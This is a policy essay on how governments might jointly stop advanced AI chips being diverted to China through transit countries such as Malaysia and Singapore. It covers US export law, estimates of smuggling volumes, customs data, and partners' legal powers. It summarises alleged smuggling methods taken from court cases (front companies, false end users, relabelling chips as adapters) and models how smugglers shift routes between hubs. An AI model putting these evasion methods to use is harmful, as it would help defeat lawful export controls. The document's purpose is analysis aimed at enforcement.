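# Multilateral enforcement against the diversion of AI chips and other dual-use technology, and the part of third countries

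## What diversion is and why one country cannot stop it alone

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or know-how may go to certain places, users or uses. They cover weapons and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips are dual-use because the same processor can train a customer-service chatbot or a targeting system. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a destination, user or use that its licence or the law does not allow. It often runs through a third country, one that neither imposes the control nor is its target. Governments can form an enforcement coalition, agreeing through a treaty or a much looser arrangement to help one another detect, stop and punish diversion.

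In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) oversees dual-use goods. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, covers a very wide range of products, most of which need no licence for most destinations. Whether a shipment needs one depends on how BIS classifies the item, where it is going, who will use it and what for. BIS's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* makes clear that the regulations cover even purely civilian goods.

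The controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, when BIS began requiring a licence to sell the most capable ones to China. Nvidia, the leading designer, kept selling slightly slower versions there, which BIS judged nearly as good for training AI models, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brought many more chips under control from November 2023. BIS put these rules into force before the public comment period had ended, partly to prevent stockpiling, according to *Export Controls* (2024) by GAO, the congressional audit office. In December 2024 BIS blacklisted 140 more companies and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence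 Diffusion* (2025), issued in the Biden administration's last days, would have set up licensing tiers for the whole world, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. BIS reopened a licensed route to China for some chips in January 2026, then tightened the rules on third countries in November 2026.

### The journey of one server

An Nvidia AI server typically holds eight processors, which Nvidia designs in California and TSMC fabricates in Taiwan. TSMC's production lines depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced kind. The memory comes mostly from South Korea. CSIS cites an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches the end customer. A server maker, perhaps also in Taiwan, installs the processors and sells the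 server to a distributor in, say, Singapore. The distributor sells it to a reseller in Malaysia, which has named a local data-centre company as the customer, although a company in Shenzhen has paid for the server.

American law applies to this server even though it may never enter the United States. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a re-export as the shipment of an item under the regulations from one foreign country to another, so the legs from Taiwan to Singapore and from Singapore to Malaysia both count. A handover between two companies inside Malaysia is an "in-country transfer", which the regulations also cover. When goods pass through one country on their way to another, BIS treats the shipment as a re-export to the country where they end up. If the Singapore distributor knows that the server is going on to Shenzhen, it is re-exporting to China, even if the shipping papers name another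 destination.

The same chain of sales can be lawful if the Malaysian customer is real and keeps the machine for its own work, so diversion is hard to spot from the exporter's end. The designer, the server maker and the distributor may each have sold to a plausible buyer in a permitted country, while any evidence of diversion, such as an empty rack, a second set of invoices or a crate on its way back to the airport, is in Malaysia. In this example Malaysia is a transit country, a third country through which controlled goods pass, or in which someone resells them, on the way to a restricted buyer.

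American prosecutors have described several such chains, and the methods are not sophisticated. In Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the law firm summarises three cases from 2025:

- The defendants in the ALX Solutions case allegedly set up their Californian company 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips they sold. They routed shipments through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, listed the forwarders as the final customers, and declared the chips as low-technology goods.
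- Another group allegedly bought chips through a Florida front company called Janford Realtor, with fake contracts that named end users in Malaysia and Thailand.
- In the largest case, Operation Gatekeeper, a network allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Workers in American warehouses replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented brand and described the goods as "adapters".

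### Smuggling, renting and buying under licence

Companies in China have had three ways to get access to restricted American chips, and public debate often fails to distinguish them. One is smuggling, as with the server on its way to Shenzhen. Smuggling in this sense is always diversion, because somebody has moved controlled hardware to a place or a user without the legally required permission.

When a Chinese customer rents hardware, it stays in a data centre in Malaysia, or anywhere else outside China. The customer sends work to it over the internet and receives only the output, not chips or code. For years BIS did not regard this remote access as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity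 over a network was outside the regulations.

The result was an odd distinction between owning chips and leasing them. Since November 2023 a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. Some exporters doubted whether this requirement had survived the abandonment of the 2025 framework, but BIS told them that it had, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5* (2026) and Holland & Knight (2026). A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to fill its own data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia processors, but usually nobody needed one if a Malaysian company bought the same processors and leased them to the Chinese company.

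Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers, some of whom reportedly hid their identity behind intermediaries. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence when a data centre provides large-scale computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) presented the change as a way to keep data centres in third countries from becoming a way around the controls on shipments. The earlier rentals seem to have been largely lawful, though there is some doubt about particular arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS made assertions about the legal status of past deployments that the firm considers contestable.

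Chinese buyers can also purchase some chips with permission. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China case by case, rather than presuming denial as before. The chip must fall below separate limits on memory bandwidth and total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The performance limit is 21,000, and the H200 scores about 15,800. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An American laboratory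 must test the chips before export.

An export licence covers a particular route and buyer rather than the chip itself. An H200 can go from the United States to an approved user in China, but applications to re-export the same model from Malaysia to China, or to supply it to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia, still face a presumption of denial. A licensed chip can also be diverted later if the buyer resells it or lets an unauthorised party use it. Tang and Tran doubt that American officials could reliably detect this, because chips can change hands after import and shell companies can hide who benefits.

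Finding American chips in a Chinese laboratory does not prove diversion. CSIS notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800s, which export controls did not cover until October 2023, and reportedly trained an earlier model on A100s stockpiled before the first rules took effect. Those purchases were possible because the controls had gaps or came late, and better policing in Singapore would not have prevented them.

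The three routes are also substitutes for one another. Tang and Tran expect demand for rented computing to fall if licensed H200s become plentiful in China, since owning hardware can be cheaper and less exposed to policy changes. If governments restrict renting while chips remain obtainable, some customers may go back to buying hardware, including from smugglers. A transit country that saw little smuggling while renting was easy might therefore see more now, though it is too early to have evidence of this.

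### How far American law reaches

The United States claims authority over the server in Malaysia on several grounds. The simplest is that its regulations cover goods of American origin wherever they are. They also cover anything physically in the United States, even if it is only passing through, and some foreign products that contain American parts. BIS's *What is a reexport?* explains that a foreign product falls under the rules when controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is bound for countries that Washington designates as supporters of terrorism. A $1 million machine built in Germany with $300,000 of such parts is therefore over the usual 25 percent threshold.

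Neither ground fits an AI processor very well, because TSMC makes it in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends control to foreign-made items that are the direct product of American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Chip factories everywhere rely on American design software and American machines, so a processor that has never been in the United States can still fall under American control. The rule has several versions for different products and destinations. The version for advanced computing applies worldwide, and BIS kept it that way in November 2026. Another, from December 2024, covers foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip, and CSIS reads the definition of such chips as broad enough to include effectively every chip.

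BIS can also apply controls to a particular person or company. Its Entity List names foreign parties that it believes are involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, or are at serious risk of becoming involved. Nobody may send them the specified items without a licence, and BIS usually presumes that it will refuse one. The requirement applies whether the listed party is the buyer, a forwarding agent or other intermediary, or the end user. A further rule restricts what American citizens and companies may do to support certain activities abroad, even where no American goods are involved.

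### Why the reach stops at the border

These are all powers to make rules, and international law limits the power to enforce them abroad more strictly. A state may often legislate for conduct abroad, within limits that other states dispute, but it may not send its officers to search a warehouse, seize a crate or arrest a suspect in another state's territory without that state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this principle in the *Lotus* case of 1927, and governments still hold to it. The United States can therefore declare the sale in Malaysia illegal, but its officers cannot open the crate there unless Malaysia consents.

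Even a government that is willing to help may lack legal grounds to hold a shipment. Malaysian customs officers, for example, act under Malaysian law, and breaching an American regulation is not automatically an offence in Malaysia.

Even at a distance, BIS can fine a company, put it on the Entity List or cut it off from American exports altogether. That last threat is serious for a large distributor with a long-term business in American technology, but much less so for a shell company set up for a handful of transactions, whose owners can register another one. BIS can also ask for an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. ALX Solutions failed one in Singapore. But an inspector needs the host government's permission to make the visit, and a failed check does not recover the chips.

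The criminal cases fit this pattern, because much of the alleged conduct took place in the United States, where American agents could subpoena records, examine warehouses and make arrests. ALX Solutions was a Californian company, Janford Realtor was a Floridian one, and two of the Gatekeeper defendants ran businesses in Virginia and New York. American agents could do far less about a chain that runs from Taiwan through Singapore and Malaysia with no American company in it. The published cases therefore probably over-represent the schemes that American investigators are best placed to find. Money is not the main obstacle. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 percent for the 2026 fiscal year, which pays for more investigators and analysts but does not give them the right to enter buildings in Malaysia.

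Enforcement against diversion needs more partners than controls on supply do, including countries that make no advanced chips but have a busy port, a freight industry or cheap power for data centres. Their governments may have no dispute with China and a lot of trade to lose. Much of the writing on why Washington needs allies is about supply, where the task is to persuade a few rich producers to adopt similar rules. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, stresses that Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands make memory chips and manufacturing equipment that China needs, so American restrictions achieve little if those countries go on selling. An American official told Reuters in 2022 that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

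CSIS found that American allies can generally impose at least some chip controls of their own, and concluded that a lack of legal authority alone could not explain why they had not matched Washington's. Their capacity to enforce controls and their willingness to act also mattered. Both are likely to matter in transit countries too, where the customs service may be small and the re-export trade valuable. The practical question is whether allied and transit countries can supply the enforcement that the exporter lacks, and on what terms they would agree to do so.

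## Measuring diversion and mapping its routes

A coalition needs to know roughly how many chips are diverted, and through which countries, before it asks Malaysia or Vietnam to inspect more cargo. Researchers base the public estimates on indictments, press investigations, online listings and customs data. The totals are uncertain by a factor of five or more, and the evidence on routes is even less complete.

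### Estimating the total

In an early estimate, the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China in 2023. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the figure for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

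The 2025 paper modelled two ways of smuggling at scale. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large volumes directly from server makers or chip companies, and ship part of the stock to China. The paper gave each unknown, such as the number of fronts or the size of an order, a range of values, then used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown and calculates the total. The estimate is the spread of those totals.

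CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 processors and card listings about 400, which implied some 100,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023) on sale in December 2024. CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they do not have, and several sellers can advertise the same ones.

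*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the most detailed estimate so far. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a newer B200 as more than two. The median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

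Epoch's estimate combines two models. The first is based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain. Epoch listed twelve alleged cases, from a student with six chips to the Super Micro indictment, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that the known cases make up about a quarter of the total. There is no direct evidence for that rate, so Epoch drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent).

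The estimate depends heavily on this assumption, as a rough calculation shows. The midpoints of Epoch's ranges for the two largest cases, reduced by its 20 percent allowance for inaccurate reporting, add up to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If the known cases are a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 600,000. If they are 80 percent, it is about 190,000, and if they are 10 percent, it is 1.5 million. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the range seems to come from uncertainty about how much smuggling goes undetected.

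The second model starts from the grey market in China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers can operate fairly openly. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold (roughly 200 to 12,000 a year). It allowed for bigger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, and the *Financial Times* found one dealer that had sold almost $400 million worth of chips. Epoch also added an estimate for chips that don't pass through dealers. The model's median is about 700,000.

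The agreement between the models does not confirm their estimates, because the models are not independent. Some of the same chips probably appear in both, and Epoch took most of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS. Epoch compares its results with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk, but that estimate also starts from the CNAS figure for 2024. All three rely on a small number of press investigations.

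About nine-tenths of the computing power in the list of cases also comes from just two of them, the Super Micro case and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies smuggling. Epoch counted about 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit, though Epoch allowed that none may have gone to China. Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of them, as Grunewald (2026) notes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. New reporting can also raise the total. The Information's *How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* described a network that allegedly arranged shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS estimate, puts the number of chips at about 240,000, which is about half of the 466,000 physical chips in Epoch's median estimate, but the overlap with Megaspeed's purchases is unknown.

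People often confuse physical chips with H100-equivalents. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This looks much lower than Epoch's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, but it is close to Epoch's count of physical chips. The share of China's computing power that comes from smuggled chips is less certain than either number, because China's total computing power is also an estimate.

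None of these smuggling figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Better cargo inspections would affect only the smuggled chips.

I would not rely much on the medians for a coalition's purposes. The lower end of Epoch's range is large enough to justify a serious enforcement effort, and a more precise total would not help governments decide where to direct that effort.

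### What customs records can show

Customs data come in two forms. A shipment record describes one consignment and usually lists the sender, the receiver, the declared goods and their value. Aggregate statistics give the total trade in a category of goods between two countries.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, had earlier found six shipments worth $642,060 to two Chinese companies. It traced one route through Etron Vietnam to Suzhou Etron Technologies in China. Such records help investigators because they name companies and give dates.

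They are a poor guide to volume. At $25,000 per H100, roughly the manufacturer's price implied by two of Epoch's cases, $13.4 million would buy about 540 chips. Epoch's median for 2024 and 2025 is almost 900 times that number.

The gap exists mainly because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and smugglers have good reason not to name them. The Gatekeeper defendants allegedly called their chips "adapters", and CNAS cites dealers who relabelled shipments as tea or toys. The records therefore over-represent traders who were careless or saw no need to hide. Coverage is also uneven because only some customs services release shipment records, and investigators can lose track of a chip when it changes hands inside a transit country. C4ADS acknowledges that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. For the same reasons, its 50 shipments are not a reliable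 guide to how traffic divides between Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

C4ADS also looked for chips inside China. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found that universities and research institutions had procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The chips were often part of large orders for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers. One contract covered four A100s for a state-owned telecommunications institute. Such a contract is good evidence of who has restricted chips but gives little information about their routes, and an A100 could have entered China lawfully before October 2022.

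Aggregate statistics cover far more trade, but they make it hard to tell what the goods are. Nvidia classifies its servers under customs heading 8471 and its graphics cards and accelerators under 8473. Heading 8471 also includes cheap laptops, as TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, points out. A surge in trade may therefore have nothing to do with AI, and even a surge in AI chips may not involve diversion. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion worth of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. Some may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres quickly, buyers had reason to stock up before American licensing rules due that May, and Super Micro had just opened a factory in Johor that could ship up to 5,000 server racks a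 month.

A better method is to compare both countries' records of the same trade. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Epoch AI's Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce this pattern if traders lied to Malaysian customs but declared the servers correctly in China because they had less to fear there. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent roughly 100,000 chips. That is about a fifth of Epoch's estimate, and far more than anyone has traced shipment by shipment.

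Such gaps can also have innocent causes. Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the exporter says the goods are going. A server built in Johor and sold through a Hong Kong dealer can appear as an import from Malaysia in China's figures and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. The gap is a good reason to examine Malaysian cargo more closely, but it does not prove that any particular shipment was illegal.

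### Tracing individual machines

Court records and serial numbers provide the most precise evidence of routes. According to The Wire China's account of the American case against Hao Global, the company bought 60 circuit boards, each holding up to eight H100s, from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. It had told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier took the boards from North Carolina to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

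Manufacturers can sometimes trace a machine found in China back to the customer they sold it to. In November 2026 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte traced servers reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). This method shows where the goods left the legitimate supply chain, but someone must first find the machine and read its serial number.

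Another technique needs no access to the hardware. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found fingerprints of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in Chinese AI models. The method could help show which companies use restricted chips, but it does not by itself reveal a route, because a model trained on rented chips in Johor might carry the same traces as one trained on smuggled chips in Shanghai.

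The evidence is strongest for Malaysia, which appears in shipment records, trade statistics, seizures and serial-number traces. Singapore and Thailand appear mainly in criminal cases, and Vietnam and India mainly in shipment records. Hong Kong is often the last stop before mainland China. The same hubs can also serve other buyers. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found a reseller offering servers from Malaysia to Russian customers, and GZERO Media's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* cites trade data on shipments from India to Russia. Nobody has published a credible breakdown of total diversion by country.

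### What happens when one hub gets stricter

Even a perfect map might not stay accurate, because smugglers can change routes. Suppose they send 100,000 chips a year to China, divided evenly between five hubs, and each hub intercepts 5 percent, or 5,000 chips in total. One hub then raises its rate to 50 percent. If the smugglers keep their routes, that hub intercepts 10,000 of its 20,000 chips and the other four intercept 4,000 of their 80,000, for a total of 14,000. If the smugglers instead move all their shipments to the other four hubs, all 100,000 chips face the 5 percent rate and the total falls back to 5,000.

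| Interception rates | What smugglers do | Chips caught | Chips reaching China |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 5% at all five hubs | Use all five equally | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 50% at one hub, 5% at four | Keep their old routes | 14,000 | 86,000 |
| 50% at one hub, 5% at four | Move to the other four | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 50% at four hubs, 5% at one | Move to the fifth | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 50% at all five hubs | Use all five equally | 50,000 | 50,000 |

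The fourth row is the most discouraging for a coalition. Four of the five countries have paid for much better enforcement, but the total number of smuggled chips caught has not changed. The strict hubs would also look successful when judged individually, since fewer smuggled chips would pass through them.

This result depends on smugglers knowing which hubs are strict and being able to move cheaply. If only some of the traffic leaves, the benefit shrinks in proportion. With one strict hub, the hubs catch 14,000 minus 90 for every percentage point of the strict hub's traffic that moves, so they still catch 9,500 when half of it moves.

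Whether smugglers gain by moving depends on the cost of the new route. Eight H100s at $25,000 each are worth $200,000. A smuggler would lose $100,000 of that on average at the strict hub and $10,000 at another, so switching saves money unless the new route adds more than $90,000 in costs. If the strict hub had raised its rate only to 10 percent, the difference would be $10,000, and many smugglers might not move. Modest improvements in one country may therefore cause less displacement than large ones.

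The example also assumes that smugglers always send 100,000 chips, so it probably understates what common enforcement could do. Epoch reports that smuggled hardware can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. With 5 percent interception, a smuggler who spends $100 on chips gets back between $143 and $190 on average. With 50 percent interception everywhere, the smuggler gets back between $75 and $100, before freight and bribes. Some smugglers would stop, or Chinese buyers would have to pay more. On the other hand, the example allows no sixth hub, although many other countries have an airport and a few freight forwarders that smugglers could use.

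Interception here means stopping chips before they reach China. It is much harder than detection in Epoch's model, which includes learning about a scheme a year after the chips have gone. The 5 percent figure is only illustrative and may be too high. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million) in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), and a further $12.2 million worth in a case announced in October. If the whole gap in the Malaysian trade figures was smuggling and continued at the same yearly pace, the two seizures would be less than 2 percent of the value smuggled in a year.

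Smugglers respond quickly to changes in the rules. The defendants in the ALX Solutions case allegedly founded their company within three weeks of a new licensing requirement, and the *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion worth of chips reached China in the months after Washington restricted the H20. Tom's Hardware observed that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia also sped up after the United States restricted chip sales to China, although customs codes do not distinguish AI servers from laptops. These examples are only weak evidence that smugglers switch countries when a particular hub tightens its controls.

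Malaysia offers a more direct test, with the opposite result. The government began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in July 2025. Gigabyte's servers still went to a Malaysian customer late that year, and both of the 2026 seizures involved falsely declared servers on their way to another Asian country, according to The Straits Times and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). So at least some smugglers stayed. Seizures cannot show how many left, and a permit rule with little inspection may not have given them much reason to leave.

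Displacement probably also varies with the type of smuggler. A shell company that buys from resellers can move to another country in weeks. A front company with a real data centre, local staff and a relationship with Nvidia would lose more by moving, so stricter checks in one country may catch or deter more of its smuggling.

The November 2026 rule should provide better evidence of how easily diversion shifts between countries. It requires licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but does not name Vietnam or India, where C4ADS has already found diverted shipments. If diversion shifts easily, server imports into Vietnam and India should rise faster in 2027 than data-centre construction there can explain.

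## Checking which governments have the legal power to act

Customs officers act under their own country's law, so a coalition has to check what each partner's law allows. Most countries wrote their export control laws to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and these laws are hard to apply to commercial AI chips.

### The powers a partner needs

The simplest power is to put the chips on a control list, so that exporting them requires a permit whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Most governments base their lists on those of four international groups. The main one for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members usually add items once a year and do so by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block an addition. CSIS found that an addition can take up to three years even when conditions are favourable. Because US chip controls go beyond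 these lists, a partner that wants to match them must be able to list items on its own.

A catch-all control lets officials stop an unlisted item because of its suspected use or user. The trigger is usually a link to weapons of mass destruction (WMD) or, in some countries, to military use. Officials could stop a server going to a nuclear weapons laboratory, but normally could not stop the same server going to a retailer to train a shopping assistant.

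Officials also need power over goods that are only passing through. Goods in transit cross a country on their way elsewhere, while transshipped goods move from one ship or aircraft to another. Nobody formally imports these goods, so a law written for ordinary exports may not apply.

A broker arranges a sale between other countries and may never handle the goods. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question* (2025), Singapore's foreign minister said that Nvidia booked 22 percent of its sales to entities with operations in Singapore, while only about 1 percent physically went there. Such invoicing is common in Singapore, where many companies have regional headquarters. But a dealer could divert chips from a Singapore office without the goods ever passing through the country, and the government could then act against the dealer only if it had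 legal power over brokers.

A government needs controls on services to restrict remote access. These controls can also cover technical help, such as an engineer's advice to a foreign chip factory.

Finally, a government could make breaching another country's export rules a domestic offence, but few want to let a foreign ministry decide what is a crime on their territory. A milder version is to ask exporters for the foreign licence before issuing a domestic permit, as Malaysia now does.

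### What CSIS found among American allies

CSIS compared the laws of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in March 2025, with China as a further comparison. It sorted American controls into lists of goods, restrictions on named users, restrictions on uses, and controls on services. It looked for equivalents in official documents and statements, and spoke to some of the officials responsible. It also checked whether each government could aim a control at a single country or apply it to goods made abroad.

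The allies had different legal routes to controlling goods outside the multilateral lists:

- The EU cannot impose uniform chip controls on its members, but Article 9 of its dual-use regulation lets each member add items for reasons of public security. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to restrict chipmaking equipment.
- Germany had 20 dual-use items on its national list that were not in the multilateral agreements. Its officials said that they could target a single country only through sanctions.
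- Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023 under a law dating from 1949.
- South Korea could originally list only what the multilateral groups had agreed. An amendment in August 2024 opened the way to items agreed by a smaller set of countries, but the government had not yet used it for advanced chip technology.
- Taiwan required licences for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment going to China, which made it a partial exception to the allies' avoidance of controls aimed at China.

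Beyond lists of controlled items, the allies had much less legal power than the United States. None had a meaningful equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule. As an example of the consequences, CSIS cited Japan's 2019 restrictions on sales of certain chemicals to South Korea, after which Japanese companies lawfully moved production to their Korean subsidiaries. The EU and its members could restrict named companies only through sanctions, which require unanimity. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had lists of restricted users, but the grounds for listing were narrower than for the American Entity List. Allied catch-all controls covered only WMD and some military uses, apart from an untested EU power over cyber-surveillance. Allied controls on services were similarly narrow, and Taiwan had none.

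Some of this is now out of date. CSIS had found no ally that publicly put Chinese AI and chip companies on a list of restricted users, but Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list in June 2025. Later that year, the EU added items that Russia had blocked at Wassenaar to its common control list, and Japan widened its catch-all control for conventional weapons. All three made these changes under existing laws.

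That supports CSIS's main claim, that a lack of capacity or will often matters more than a lack of legal power. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing powers for restrictions they had thought would need new legislation. South Korea's parliament removed a legal obstacle, but no new chip controls had followed by the time of the study. There is less evidence on capacity. CSIS noted that BIS received $222.4 million in 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to give its export control office in 2025, but this comparison shows little without the number of licences and cases each office handles.

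CSIS mainly examined whether countries that make chips and equipment could restrict their own exports. It did not examine Malaysia, Singapore or any other Southeast Asian hub, or compare powers over transit or brokers. Its conclusion that allies had "most or all" of the authority they needed is most convincing for lists of controlled goods. CSIS recommended new legislation where an ally could not otherwise create an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

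### Malaysia's permit

Malaysia acted quickly under a law it already had. On 14 July 2025, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting such chips would need a permit, with immediate effect. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all control, while it considered adding the chips to Malaysia's list of strategic items.

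Relying on section 12 has left some doubt about what the law requires. The section obliges traders to notify the ministry 30 days before moving an unlisted item if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that somebody will use it for a "restricted activity". The Act defines that as activity supporting WMD or their delivery systems, or dealings with people engaged in it. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a Malaysian law firm's analysis, concludes that on a plain reading a trader with no reason to suspect such a use need not give notice. Baker McKenzie, in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, considered it unclear how strictly officials would treat sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

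The ministry still describes the permit as a general requirement. In November 2026 it said that companies "must first obtain a permit" before sending high-performance American AI chips out of Malaysia or through it (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). A defendant could still argue that the Act requires a permit only where there is a suspected link to WMD. Listing the chips would remove that argument, because a listed item needs a permit whatever its use. The government had apparently not listed them by July 2026, when it still called them "unlisted strategic goods" in a notification to the World Trade Organization (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026).

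Where the permit is required, American law applies indirectly. Baker McKenzie notes that the directive copies its main chip thresholds from the American rules and that applicants must supply a re-export licence from the country of origin. A trader who wants to send H100s from Malaysia to Shenzhen would therefore need a BIS licence to get a Malaysian permit. Both law firms point out that the directive covers advanced chips from any country, which makes it broader in that respect than the ministry's announcement.

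The penalties are substantial for an individual but less so for a large trading company. An individual who knowingly breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to 10 million ringgit, according to Rahmat Lim. The maximum fine for a company is 20 million ringgit (about $5 million), less than two-fifths of the value of the 72 servers that Malaysian customs seized in June 2026.

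Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, so officials have no licensing records with which to compare the number of chips each importer brought in with the number still in server racks. Customs declarations are a poor substitute because the heading for servers also covers laptops.

Remote access is a larger gap. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose who uses their machines, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia's contracts go further than Malaysian law by requiring its cloud partners to provide some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. When Washington introduced its November 2026 rule, Malaysia asked for clarification on how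 it applied to data-centre services for third parties, according to *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (The Star, 2026).

### Singapore's refusal to enforce unilateral controls

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act is fairly complete. It covers exports, transshipment, transit and brokering, and includes a catch-all control for WMD, but it follows the multilateral lists. Chambers' *Singapore Customs Circular Highlights Compliance Expectations for Advanced Semiconductors and AI Technologies* explains that advanced chips need a licence if they meet the technical specifications in a 2024 order under the Act. The American controls go further, and Singapore's government doesn't enforce the additional restrictions.

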